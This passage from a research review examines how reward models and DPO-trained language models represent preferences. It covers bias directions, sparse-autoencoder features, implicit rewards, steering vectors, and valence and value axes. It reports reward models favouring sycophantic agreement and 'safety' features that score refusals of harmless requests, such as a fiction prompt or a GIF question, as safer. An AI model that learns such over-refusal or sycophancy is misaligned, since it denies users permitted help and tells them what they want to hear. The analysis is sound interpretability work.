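Before the removal, the Llama-based Skywork model almost always preferred the correct answer without a hedge on multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, whether or not it could identify that answer as correct. Afterward, it preferred the unhedged version 65% of the time when it could identify the correct answer, and only about a third of the time when it couldn't. This looks like a standard of honesty about uncertainty, previously masked by its dislike of hedges. A simpler explanation is that a hedge may move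 an answer's score toward the middle, which helps answers the model rates poorly and hurts those it rates highly.

A related experiment shows that removal can also destroy useful information. A statement of low, medium or high confidence was added to each answer, and the experiment measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for higher confidence and whether it got the question right. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based Skywork model. Subtracting only half of each direction left the Skywork correlation unchanged.

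The results of all five reward models also depended on where the correct answer appeared in the list of options. On multiple-choice math problems, the DeBERTa model's accuracy varied across the four positions with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, and removal cut this to 4.3. The newer models had smaller standard deviations, from 7.6 to 17.2 points, but removal helped them little, at most reducing the deviation from 10.8 to 7.9.

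### Why agreement and style are harder to remove

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues had the user suggest an answer. They used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so any change was due to the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases.

Removing a direction for agreement did not solve this, and it reduced useful agreement much more than harmful agreement. Averaged over the five models and four datasets, the rate of agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 44% to 38%. On questions that the reward models got wrong on their own, agreement with a user who was right fell from 51% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

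This is probably because agreeing with the user is sometimes correct. A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, and the same activations seem to raise the score whether the suggestion is true or false. The newer models usually penalized a hedge regardless of the answer, so cancelling the average penalty worked well. Removing one direction can't combine a suggestion with the model's other information about the question, which is necessary to handle it properly.

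The team also tested whether reward models favor style, meaning text that resembles the output of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much probability it assigned to a response relative to the other models, and correlated this with the reward across 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The largest was 0.37, and all five reward models gave higher scores to text to which one Qwen model assigned relatively high probability. But the comparison doesn't hold quality fixed, and the Qwen model may simply assign higher probability to good answers. The team argues that style resists removal because it was hard to separate with a classifier and is mixed with content in ways that vary by prompt, but they did not report removing a style direction and rescoring the responses.

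Fein and colleagues use these results to divide biases into low-complexity ones (length, hedging, position), which a single direction captures fairly well, and high-complexity ones (sycophancy, style), which it doesn't. To support this division, they also trained a classifier to separate two groups of answers using the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. A classifier score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing.

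| Bias | Before removing a direction | After removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

These figures don't divide neatly into two groups. Removing one direction eliminated style at least as thoroughly as it eliminated length, and position was sometimes as hard to detect as style. The sycophancy classifier, unlike the others, had to separate agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, instead of detecting agreement itself. The division is a reasonable summary of which repairs worked, with position as a doubtful member of the first group, but it is weaker evidence that reward models represent the two kinds of bias differently. Whether a feature carries information that a good score needs may better predict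 which repairs work, and would also explain why removing the confidence directions harmed one model and helped another.

### Features with names

A researcher using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into thousands of features and leaves the researcher to work out what they mean. It approximates each hidden state as a sum of fixed directions:

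h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Each d is a feature's direction, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. Training makes the sum closely match the original hidden state while keeping most z values at zero. Researchers then show a language model the texts that activate a feature and ask it to describe the feature. In the final layer, a feature contributes z × (w · d) to the score. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), built for studying reward models, computes this contribution for every feature. The sum never matches the hidden state exactly, so a small part of the reward remains unexplained.

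In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the features into the reward model itself. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model using ordinary text, then replaced the layers above with a linear layer over the autoencoder's features. They froze the autoencoder and trained the rest on the public Skywork preference data. Each score from the resulting model, SARM, is a weighted sum of at most 192 active features out of about 65,000. GPT-4o wrote the labels in this table.

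| Label | Effect on the score | Examples of text that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | Raises it | Two final answers in boxes; a remark about reusable code |
| Ethical considerations | Raises it | Advice never to ask for sensitive information by email; an offer to discuss equality; "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask" |
| Derogatory and offensive | Lowers it | A joke about nationalities in a bar; advice to live under aliases |
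| Harmful actions and advice | Lowers it | Services that steal credit card details; instructions to delete evidence of hacking |

The last of these looks most like part of a value, because its examples share harmful content but have little obvious wording in common. The "ethical considerations" feature is less convincing, because one of its three examples is a stock closing line with no ethical content. It may respond partly to the manner of a polite assistant. The feature for calculations may partly detect boxed answers, the same cue that would have been enough to pass the math problems in RewardBench.

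Zhang and colleagues also increased the weight of a safety feature. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. Some rise was inevitable because SARM's score is a weighted sum of features. The experiment mainly shows that this feature is active on preferred safety responses and rarely on others, which would also be true of a feature that detected refusals.

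SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 for a version with a randomly initialized layer in place of the autoencoder. The pretrained features helped, but a reward model could reach most of that score without them.

### Safety or refusal?

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety features in ordinary reward models, which they trained from small Llama models on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They trained an autoencoder on each reward model's activations and compared how active each feature was on chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4o rated how relevant the features with the largest differences were to safety, and the team kept 32 with the top rating. These included features for refusing to give illegal guidance, protecting personal data, insulting language, and hacking.

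The team used these features to score every training pair by how strongly it favored safe behavior. They then reversed the labels on the 5% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new reward model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the table compares this method with other ways of choosing which pairs to reverse.

| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
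| None | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 5% at random | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 5% by the gap between the reward model's scores | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| 5% by safety features | 75.1% | 90.5% |

The features evidently identified the pairs from which the model learned specifically about safety, and did so better than GPT-4o mini. In the 1-billion-parameter reward model, reversing pairs GPT-4o mini picked left safety accuracy at 91.9%, while reversing those picked using the features lowered it to 71.8%.

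This is evidence about the training data, however, and a feature can identify informative pairs without affecting the score. To test for an effect on the score, Shi and colleagues multiplied one feature's activation by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. GPT-4o had associated this feature with refusing to take part in harmful activities and discouraging violence and misinformation. The chosen responses' scores rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. So the score depends on this feature, and only in the appropriate context, though one feature and 40 pairs are not much to generalize from.

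Some of the team's own examples suggest that the label "safety" overstates what these features detect. In one pair, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The chosen response recommends dark and unsettling descriptions, and the rejected one refuses to help with harming living beings or the environment. The safety features scored the refusal as safer. They did the same when one response explained how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon and the other refused. A feature that captured safety would distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless one that contains an alarming word, as the better reward models on RM-Bench often can.

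The low-scoring pairs also include labeling errors, such as one in which annotators preferred advice on misusing someone's personal information without getting caught. Dropping the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the larger model's safety accuracy from 94.9% to 96.5%. But dropping such pairs also removes some good examples of when not to refuse, much as patterning did.

### Features for formatting

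Formatting is easier to isolate than safety because one can delete the markup without changing the words. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 responses with Markdown formatting and then strip it out. They looked for features consistently more active on the formatted versions and set the top ten to zero while the reward model scored new responses, leaving its weights unchanged.

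Removing some formatting features from six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the richer style, while overall performance held steady. This is direct evidence that formatting features affect the score, and that a reward model can lose some of them and still judge content. The gain was about half as large as the gain from patterning on a different reward model.

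Most of the strongest candidates were in layers 1 to 3, close to the input. The team describes formatting as a surface signal that the network detects early, which makes sense for something as simple as an asterisk or a heading. But they searched only layers 0 to 9, because the autoencoders reproduced activations poorly in later layers, so the result provides little evidence about whether formatting also has representations closer to the score. Even in these layers, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's approximation shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14 before anyone removed a feature. Some of the change in accuracy could therefore come from the approximation.

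### What the features leave open

The three main weaknesses of this evidence are the labels, the way researchers select features, and where the autoencoders come from.

A language model wrote most of the feature labels from a handful of examples. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's safety ratings with people's on 500 random features. The scores were identical for over 80% and never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. This agreement supports the ratings, but the people saw the same examples as GPT-4o. If every example for a feature were a refusal of a harmful request, both would call the feature safety-related, and neither could tell whether it responds to harm or to refusal. Changing the wording while keeping the meaning is a better check. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses such changes to look for reward-model features that are unstable under them.

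Researchers also tend to choose features because they differ between chosen and rejected responses. This can select features that track any difference between the two groups, including length. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the 1,000 high-reward pieces of reasoning were also longer than the 1,000 low-reward ones. A feature that separates the two sets might respond to good reasoning, or only to a longer or more complete solution.

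Even features that predict preferences well may not be special. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models fixed and picked 128 features that were more often active on preferred responses and 128 more often active on rejected ones. They then trained a small network to score responses from how far their hidden states extended along those 256 features' directions. The table shows its accuracy with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, alongside two alternatives.

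| Input to the small network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions did nearly as well as the selected ones. Information about which response people prefer seems to be spread so widely through the hidden state that almost any large enough sample of directions recovers most of it. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has a few distinct features for truth or safety. The paper also doesn't name the individual features, so the 93.6% accuracy on truthfulness could reflect either a representation of truth or the wording typical of careful answers.

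SparseRM trained only the small network, using 1,000 pairs for each safety dataset. Like the earlier experiment with a frozen Llama model, it suggests that much of what a reward model uses is already present in the language model, although both language models had already been through instruction training. SteerRM found similar evidence for style. Its autoencoders came from the base model, yet they found formatting features that worked in six reward models. Together, these results suggest that preference training mostly connects existing representations, including those of harm and Markdown, to the score.

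But an autoencoder trained on a base model can only describe a reward model in terms of features the base model already had. If preference training creates a new feature, this method will miss it or represent it as a mixture of old ones. SAFER trained its autoencoders on the reward models' own activations, so they could have found new features, but identifying which ones were new would require a comparison with the base model. In SteerRM, the base-model autoencoders broke down sharply after layer 9, which Sun and colleagues attribute to reward-model training. If they are right, the base model's features are worst at describing the layers that preference training changed most.

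## What direct preference training changes in a language model

A policy trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model, which scores a response by how much more probable training has made it. A developer could instead train an explicit reward model from the same language model, using the same pairs and the same loss. Several teams have found that implicit reward models rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the gap to how each kind of model computes its score. An implicit reward model depends more than an explicit one on the particular words in its training responses and less on their meaning.

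### What one training step does to a paraphrase

Suppose a model has to complete "I ___", and "agree" is preferred to "disagree" in the training pair. The words "concur" and "dissent" never appear in training.

If the hidden states stay fixed, one training step changes an explicit reward model's score for any response by

change in r(new) = s × h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is a response's hidden state and s is the size of the step. The score of "concur" therefore rises if its hidden state resembles that of "agree" more than that of "disagree". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the hidden state be a single number that measures agreement: 1 for "agree", 0.9 for "concur", −0.9 for "dissent" and −1 for "disagree".

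An implicit reward model gives each word a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. The training step raises the logit of "agree", lowers that of "disagree" by the same amount, and doesn't change the logits of the other two words. But those two words still lose a little probability, because "agree" started out more probable than "disagree" and the probabilities must add up to one.

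| Word | Role in training | Starting probability | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree | Chosen | 0.5 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| concur | Absent | 0.2 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| dissent | Absent | 0.1 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| disagree | Rejected | 0.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 |

The changes are in multiples of the step size, so they can be compared only within a column. The explicit reward model now scores "concur" above "dissent". The implicit one has lowered both scores by the same amount, so it still scores them equally. Razin and colleagues prove that when responses are one token long and the hidden states stay fixed, the implicit reward model always gets 50% of pairs of unseen tokens right, the same as guessing, however well its hidden states capture meaning.

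With longer responses the result can be worse than a tie, because a paraphrase of the chosen response can lose reward while a paraphrase of the rejected one gains it. For example, raising the probability of "agree" after "Yes, I" takes probability from "concur", and lowering the probability of "disagree" after "No, I" leaves more for "dissent".

Razin and colleagues produced this reversal in practice. For prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, they wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed. Starting from four small language models, they trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. This time they let all the parameters change, including those that produce the hidden states. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were always right, but the implicit ones were right only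 about 2% of the time, so they nearly always preferred the opposite meaning.

That experiment reused the same eight responses, which makes memorizing words unusually effective. For a more realistic test, the team trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of responses judged by an AI model, and the other on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses or translated them into French and Spanish.

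| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

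The explicit reward models did better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed, but their accuracy still fell by almost nine points on paraphrases and translations. The largest gap, on mathematics from RewardBench, is hard to interpret because the benchmark's correct answers are boxed, so a model can score well on format alone.

The explicit models had no general advantage on new subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit ones were ten points better at judging mathematics and code. Reliance on particular words doesn't explain that result, and Razin and colleagues don't offer another explanation. They tested two other explanations for the gap on familiar subjects. An implicit reward adds up terms from every token in the response, whereas an explicit one depends only on the final hidden state. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability.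 They removed each difference separately and found that neither accounted for the gap.

These results complicate the classification view. The loss, the data and the language model were identical, but the learned functions were different. To predict which shortcuts a model will learn, we therefore have to consider how the model turns its internal state into a score, as well as which cues predict the label.

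### Ranking well without writing well

Some researchers had suggested a different reason for the gap. An implicit reward model is also a policy, so it may have to learn to write good responses before it can recognize them, and writing them is often harder.

Razin and colleagues tested this with the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. Each prompt described a network, the chosen response listed the points in an order that formed such a route, and the rejected response listed them in an order that didn't. With a 1-billion-parameter language model as the starting point, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit one's 98.0%. But the same implicit model never produced a correct route when asked to write one, even for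 the networks it had trained on.

This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, and a very small probability can grow many times over and still be very small. With β = 0.1, a reward margin of 0.5 requires the chosen response's probability to grow about 148 times as much as the rejected one's. A policy that started out writing a correct route once in a trillion attempts could reach that margin and still write one only about once in seven billion.

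Suppose DPO raises the probability of an honest answer from 0.1% to 10% and lowers that of a dishonest one from 99.9% to 90%. With β = 0.1, the honest answer's implicit reward is then 0.47 higher than the dishonest one's, but the model still gives the dishonest answer nine times out of ten. So finding that a DPO-trained model's implicit reward ranks honest answers higher does not show that the model usually gives them.

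### DPO as a step in one direction

Researchers can change a model's behavior without training it by adding a fixed vector to its hidden state as it writes, which they call steering. Some of them think DPO does much the same thing. The argument starts from how a language model chooses its next word. The output layer has a vector e for each word, and the word's logit is the product of that vector and the hidden state. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request, and the preferred response begins with "Sorry" and the rejected one with "Sure". Then

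log π(Sorry) − log π(Sure) = h · (e_Sorry − e_Sure)

The gap grows fastest if the hidden state moves in the direction v = e_Sorry − e_Sure. For example, let h = (2, 1), e_Sorry = (0.5, 0) and e_Sure = (0, 1.5). The gap is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so "Sorry" is about 0.6 times as probable as "Sure". Adding 0.4v gives h = (2.2, 0.4) and a gap of 0.5, which makes "Sorry" about 1.6 times as probable.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) explains that this equation is exact only for a single choice between two next tokens. In a pair of full responses, it holds only at the first position where they differ, because after that the responses have different preceding words and therefore different hidden states. The direction also depends on the two tokens, so a preference for "Paris" over "Lyon" pushes the hidden state in a different direction from a preference for "Sorry" over "Sure". The equation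 alone gives no reason to expect one direction for a whole dataset, so researchers have to measure whether there is one.

In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) mainly studied a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which they trained with DPO on two public preference datasets. For each new prompt, they subtracted the final-layer hidden state before training from the one after training, then averaged these shifts to get a single vector. Most shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with this average. Across the shifts, the strongest direction was typically more than ten times as strong as the next.

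Raina and colleagues also used the vector to change the model's behavior. Adding it to the original model's hidden states made the answers less toxic and raised their alignment scores, but adding too much made the text drift from what the user had asked. Subtracting it from the DPO-trained model nearly restored the original behavior. They conclude that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe".

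The measurements support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Even with a cosine of 0.94, each shift has a component perpendicular to the shared direction that is about a third as long as the full shift, and this component could carry prompt-specific changes. The study also didn't measure beliefs. It argues that a change along one direction is too simple to be a change in values, but that depends on what the model could already do. If pretraining has given a model both an honest and a dishonest way of answering, a shift along one direction might be enough to select the honest one. The selection view would predict a low-dimensional shift, but such a shift doesn't establish whether training selected a value or a manner of speaking.

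One direction may also be enough for some purposes but not others. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) uses preference optimization to learn a steering vector for a chosen behavior, and reports effective control. But when Ferrao and colleagues (discussed below) fitted fixed vectors to a broad preference dataset, the vectors reduced the loss much less than a small network that could adjust its output to each input.

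### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Toxic language has been the main test case for explaining DPO in detail. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared GPT-2 before and after DPO training to reduce toxicity. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Training had made the model avoid toxic text, but the parts of the network that promote toxic words were still there and could still produce them if activated.

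The explanation at the time was that direct preference optimization (DPO) works by making a few "toxic neurons" less active. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds its own vector to the hidden state, multiplied by how active the neuron is. The toxic neurons are the ones whose vectors point toward toxic words.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the account on four models. They trained each with DPO on about 24,600 pairs and had it continue 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. In each original model, they then found the 256 neurons whose vectors pointed most strongly toward toxicity and set only those to their average activity after DPO. In a separate test, they trained a probe to detect toxicity and subtracted its direction from the original model's final hidden state. The scores in the table are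 a classifier's estimates of how likely a text is to be toxic.

| Model | Before DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Toxicity direction subtracted | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.310 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.350 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. Subtracting one direction reproduces much more of the effect, from half in Mistral to 94% in Gemma. That direction came from a probe trained on internet comments, so using the average shift that DPO itself produced might reproduce even more.

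Yang and colleagues found the rest of the effect in small changes spread over all the neurons. After training, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed the hidden state less toward toxicity and the others pushed it more, for a net reduction. When the team copied the new activity of every neuron in the first group into the original model, toxicity fell below the DPO level in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in the other two models. Some overshoot is unsurprising, because this selection leaves out the neurons that pushed more toward toxicity after training.

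A change spread over all the neurons can still be a shift in one direction, since many small contributions can add up to a single vector. Researchers agree less about where in the network the change happens. Raina and colleagues found it concentrated in the upper layers, while *Alignment may be localized* reports that the effect of preference training in one model is in a few middle layers.

Toxicity is a favorable case for a simple explanation because all the training pairs differed in the same property, which one direction captures fairly well. Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once.

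### Style features and alignment features

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied which differences matter in ordinary preference data by letting models learn from it only through adjustments to labeled features. They froze two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and attached an existing sparse autoencoder and a small trainable network, the adapter, to one layer of each. At each token, the adapter takes the layer's activations as input and outputs an adjustment for every feature. Positive adjustments strengthen a feature, negative ones weaken it, and most are zero. The autoencoder turns these adjustments into a vector, which the model adds to its activations.

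The team trained the adapters on UltraFeedback with SimPO. A language model then sorted the features by their written descriptions. "Alignment" features concerned ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features concerned Markdown, lists, punctuation and the like. In the smaller model, style features made up 19% of the normally active features but about 50% of those the adapter adjusted. Alignment features fell from 23% to about 13% on the same comparison. The larger model showed the same pattern.

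A feature can be active often and still contribute little, so Ferrao and colleagues also switched off the adapter's adjustments to one category of features at a time and measured the training loss. For the last row of the table, they trained a new adapter that could not adjust style features.

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Trained adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
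| Without its adjustments to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without its adjustments to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the smaller model, removing the style adjustments undid 58% of the improvement from training, while removing the alignment adjustments undid 1%. This is among the clearest evidence that preference training can work mainly by changing presentation. In the larger model the figures were 21% and 6%, so style still mattered more, but most of the improvement remained when either category was removed.

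The last row limits the conclusion further. Without access to style features, the larger model's new adapter still achieved 96% of the original improvement, and the smaller model's achieved 70%. Style features were a convenient way to fit the preferences, but they were almost entirely replaceable in the larger model. The new adapters also scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, by 4.0 points in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger. However, features with other labels may carry information about style, and the automatic labels were only moderately reliable. Their agreement with human labels ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

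It is also unclear how much these adapters resemble ordinary preference training. With the adapters, the smaller model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 53% to 7%, and the larger model's from 76% to zero. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, dropped from 34.7% to 0.2%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapters pushed style features to extremes because SimPO, unlike DPO, has no term that keeps the policy close to a reference model. Ordinary SimPO training of all the parameters also ruined the smaller model's accuracy in mathematics but left the larger model's intact at 78%. The adapters show how to reduce the preference loss at one layer, but because they can hardly write coherent text, they are weaker evidence about what a usable chatbot learns.

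Adjusting features does not seem to make the damage inevitable. *DSPA*, by Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, uses preference data to choose which features to adjust for each prompt, and reports better scores on one conversation test and competitive scores on AlpacaEval.

Both Gemma models had already been through instruction training, so features for honesty and safety may have been influencing their answers before the adapter was added. If so, the easy improvements still available from training on UltraFeedback could have been mostly stylistic. The experiment measured what further preference training changed, and a model can depend heavily on a feature that further training does not change.

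### A direction for being on the right track

Preference training can change more than style inside a model. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied a much more general quantity, "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, which is an estimate of how likely the current course of action is to succeed.

To find a direction for it, Jiang and colleagues had Claude write 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies only "+1" or "−1" until the assistant works out the rule. They ran the first paragraph after that point through Qwen3-8B, a small language model. For each conversation, they subtracted the average activation before the words that satisfied the rule from the average activation after them, then averaged these differences over all the conversations.

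Outside the game, on competition mathematics problems, the model's activations also lay further along the resulting direction, the value axis, when the model expressed confidence in its answer. They dropped along the axis just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Steering the model upward along the axis made it less likely to reconsider, and steering it downward had the opposite effect.

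Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model with DPO, each to pick one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The trained copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The loss didn't refer to the value axis, but the preferred word also tended to move up it. The word was the highest of the options on the axis in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterward. This rate rose for 44 of the 50 words. In ordinary sentences, training raised the preferred word's value about 25 times as much as that of other words.

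The change also affected an unrelated task. When the researchers asked a trained model to use its preferred word in a program's variable names, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as it did when they steered it upward along the axis. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer, more heavily commented code when they had to use it. Training on a very narrow set of preferences had changed how confidently the model wrote code, which is hard to describe as a change in surface features because the training had nothing to do with code or comments.

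But the axis does not explain the choice of word. Even after training, the models usually picked their word, although another option was higher on the axis in most trials. When the word appeared in the user's list instead of the model's own answer, its value on the axis barely changed, and steering it upward there did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable it finds an option.

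A second direction from the same game looks more like desirability. The researchers found it by comparing a paragraph written before any positive feedback with one written after the first "+1". DPO raised the preferred word along this direction both in the user's list and in the answer. In the untrained model, steering a listed option upward along this direction increased how often the model picked it from 37.7% to 44.1%. The researchers suggest that the direction represents how likely something is to earn the user's approval.

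### Good and bad states

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) looked for valence, the quality that makes a state good or bad, in a language model. They had Claude write 448 short first-person passages, half about positive states such as relief and half about negative ones such as frustration. They ran the passages through the model, subtracted the average activation for the negative passages from the average for the positive ones, and removed the main patterns that also appeared in neutral text.

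They then tested whether this direction affects choices. A model wrote about its experience in two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They ran the finished text through the model again, steering it along the valence direction only during the passages about one zone. Then they turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The words were the same in every condition, so steering could affect the choice only through the stored results of the model's earlier computations, which it uses to produce later words.

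Berg and Kaiser found a clear effect of steering in five of seven models. Positive steering made these models more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made them less likely, in proportion to the steering strength. Directions for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor, had smaller effects in the same models.

Berg and Kaiser could see when the behavior appeared in OLMo-2-32B because its developer has published versions from each stage of training. The behavior was almost absent in the base model, still small after supervised fine-tuning, and close to its final strength after DPO. The valence direction hardly changed between the stages. DPO seems to have connected a representation from pretraining to the model's choices, as earlier evidence suggested for reward models. Berg and Kaiser compare this with a 2026 study by Han and colleagues, in which reinforcement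 learning also used an existing direction to distinguish rewarded from punished behavior.

Part of the change may be less specific to valence, since DPO may have made the model better at basing a choice on the preceding conversation, whatever its topic. The base model's choices also depended very little on the visible descriptions of the zones, and that dependence grew over the same stages. The developer had already trained these versions, so the comparison can't show which preference pairs were responsible.

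Steering apparently led the model to represent a zone as a good or bad place for anyone, not just for itself. In some runs, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model while it processed her visits. In the three models they tested, this changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. Steering also changed the model's predictions about what someone who had never been to either zone would choose. Berg and Kaiser do not claim that the models experience anything.

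### Whether valence is a human value

The value axis concerns success, and valence concerns whether a state is good or bad to be in, so neither direction is a value in the sense of a standard such as honesty or fairness. People can succeed at things they should not be doing, and a model playing a swindler whose scheme is working could be as high on the value axis as one playing a doctor whose treatment is working. Valence often conflicts with what people value. Telling a patient that a treatment has failed is honest but unpleasant, while a comforting lie may be pleasant for everyone, so a policy that simply preferred positive valence would tell the lie.

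DPO raised the trained word "grapefruit" on the value axis, although nobody has a standard by which "grapefruit" is better than "accordion". The axis followed whatever the training pairs favored. If the pairs had favored bullet points, the same training might have made the model more confident whenever it used them.

These studies weaken the claim that DPO changes only outward behavior. Preferences over single words affected a general signal of confidence, and preference training strengthened the link between a representation of good and bad states and the model's choices. A model that had learned to value honesty might well use such signals, for instance by becoming less confident as it began a convenient lie. Researchers could test this by training a model on pairs that favor honesty in one subject and checking whether its position on the value axis falls when it starts to deceive someone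 in another subject. They would need to include lies that are fluent, well formatted and likely to please the user, because otherwise a fall could be a reaction to poor writing or expected disapproval. Jiang and colleagues propose a similar experiment to test whether a model trained to misbehave assigns higher value to misbehavior.

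## Whether models generalize the value or the surface feature

RM-Bench tests whether trained reward models prefer substance to style, but not what they would have learned from different examples. Some researchers therefore also control the training examples, pairing a value with a surface feature in every one. They then separate the two in the test to see which one the model follows.

### Swapping the value and the style

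*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models generalize the value or the surface feature, using imaginary users who choose between AI agents. Suppose a user has repeatedly chosen an agent that avoids harm and addresses people formally over one that is fair and addresses people informally. The user might care more about avoiding harm than about fairness, or might just like formality. The model then has to predict which agent the user would choose if the harm-avoiding agent were informal and the fair one formal.

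| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Every example | Avoids harm, formal (the user's choice) | Fair, informal |
| Test question | Avoids harm, informal | Fair, formal |

A model predicts agent A if it follows the value and agent B if it follows the style. The benchmark's score, the deep value generalization rate, is the share of predictions that follow the value.

The 11 values include duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as correcting past errors, and social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition. GPT-4o proposed contrasts to use as surface features, and the team kept 20 that crowdworkers rated as shallow, widely applicable and balanced between the two sides. The team combined values and features into 400 sets of choices in areas such as healthcare and finance. Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 examples and one test question. The team also tried asking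 the models to reason before answering, and explicitly telling them to generalize the underlying value.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to follow the value | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
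| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
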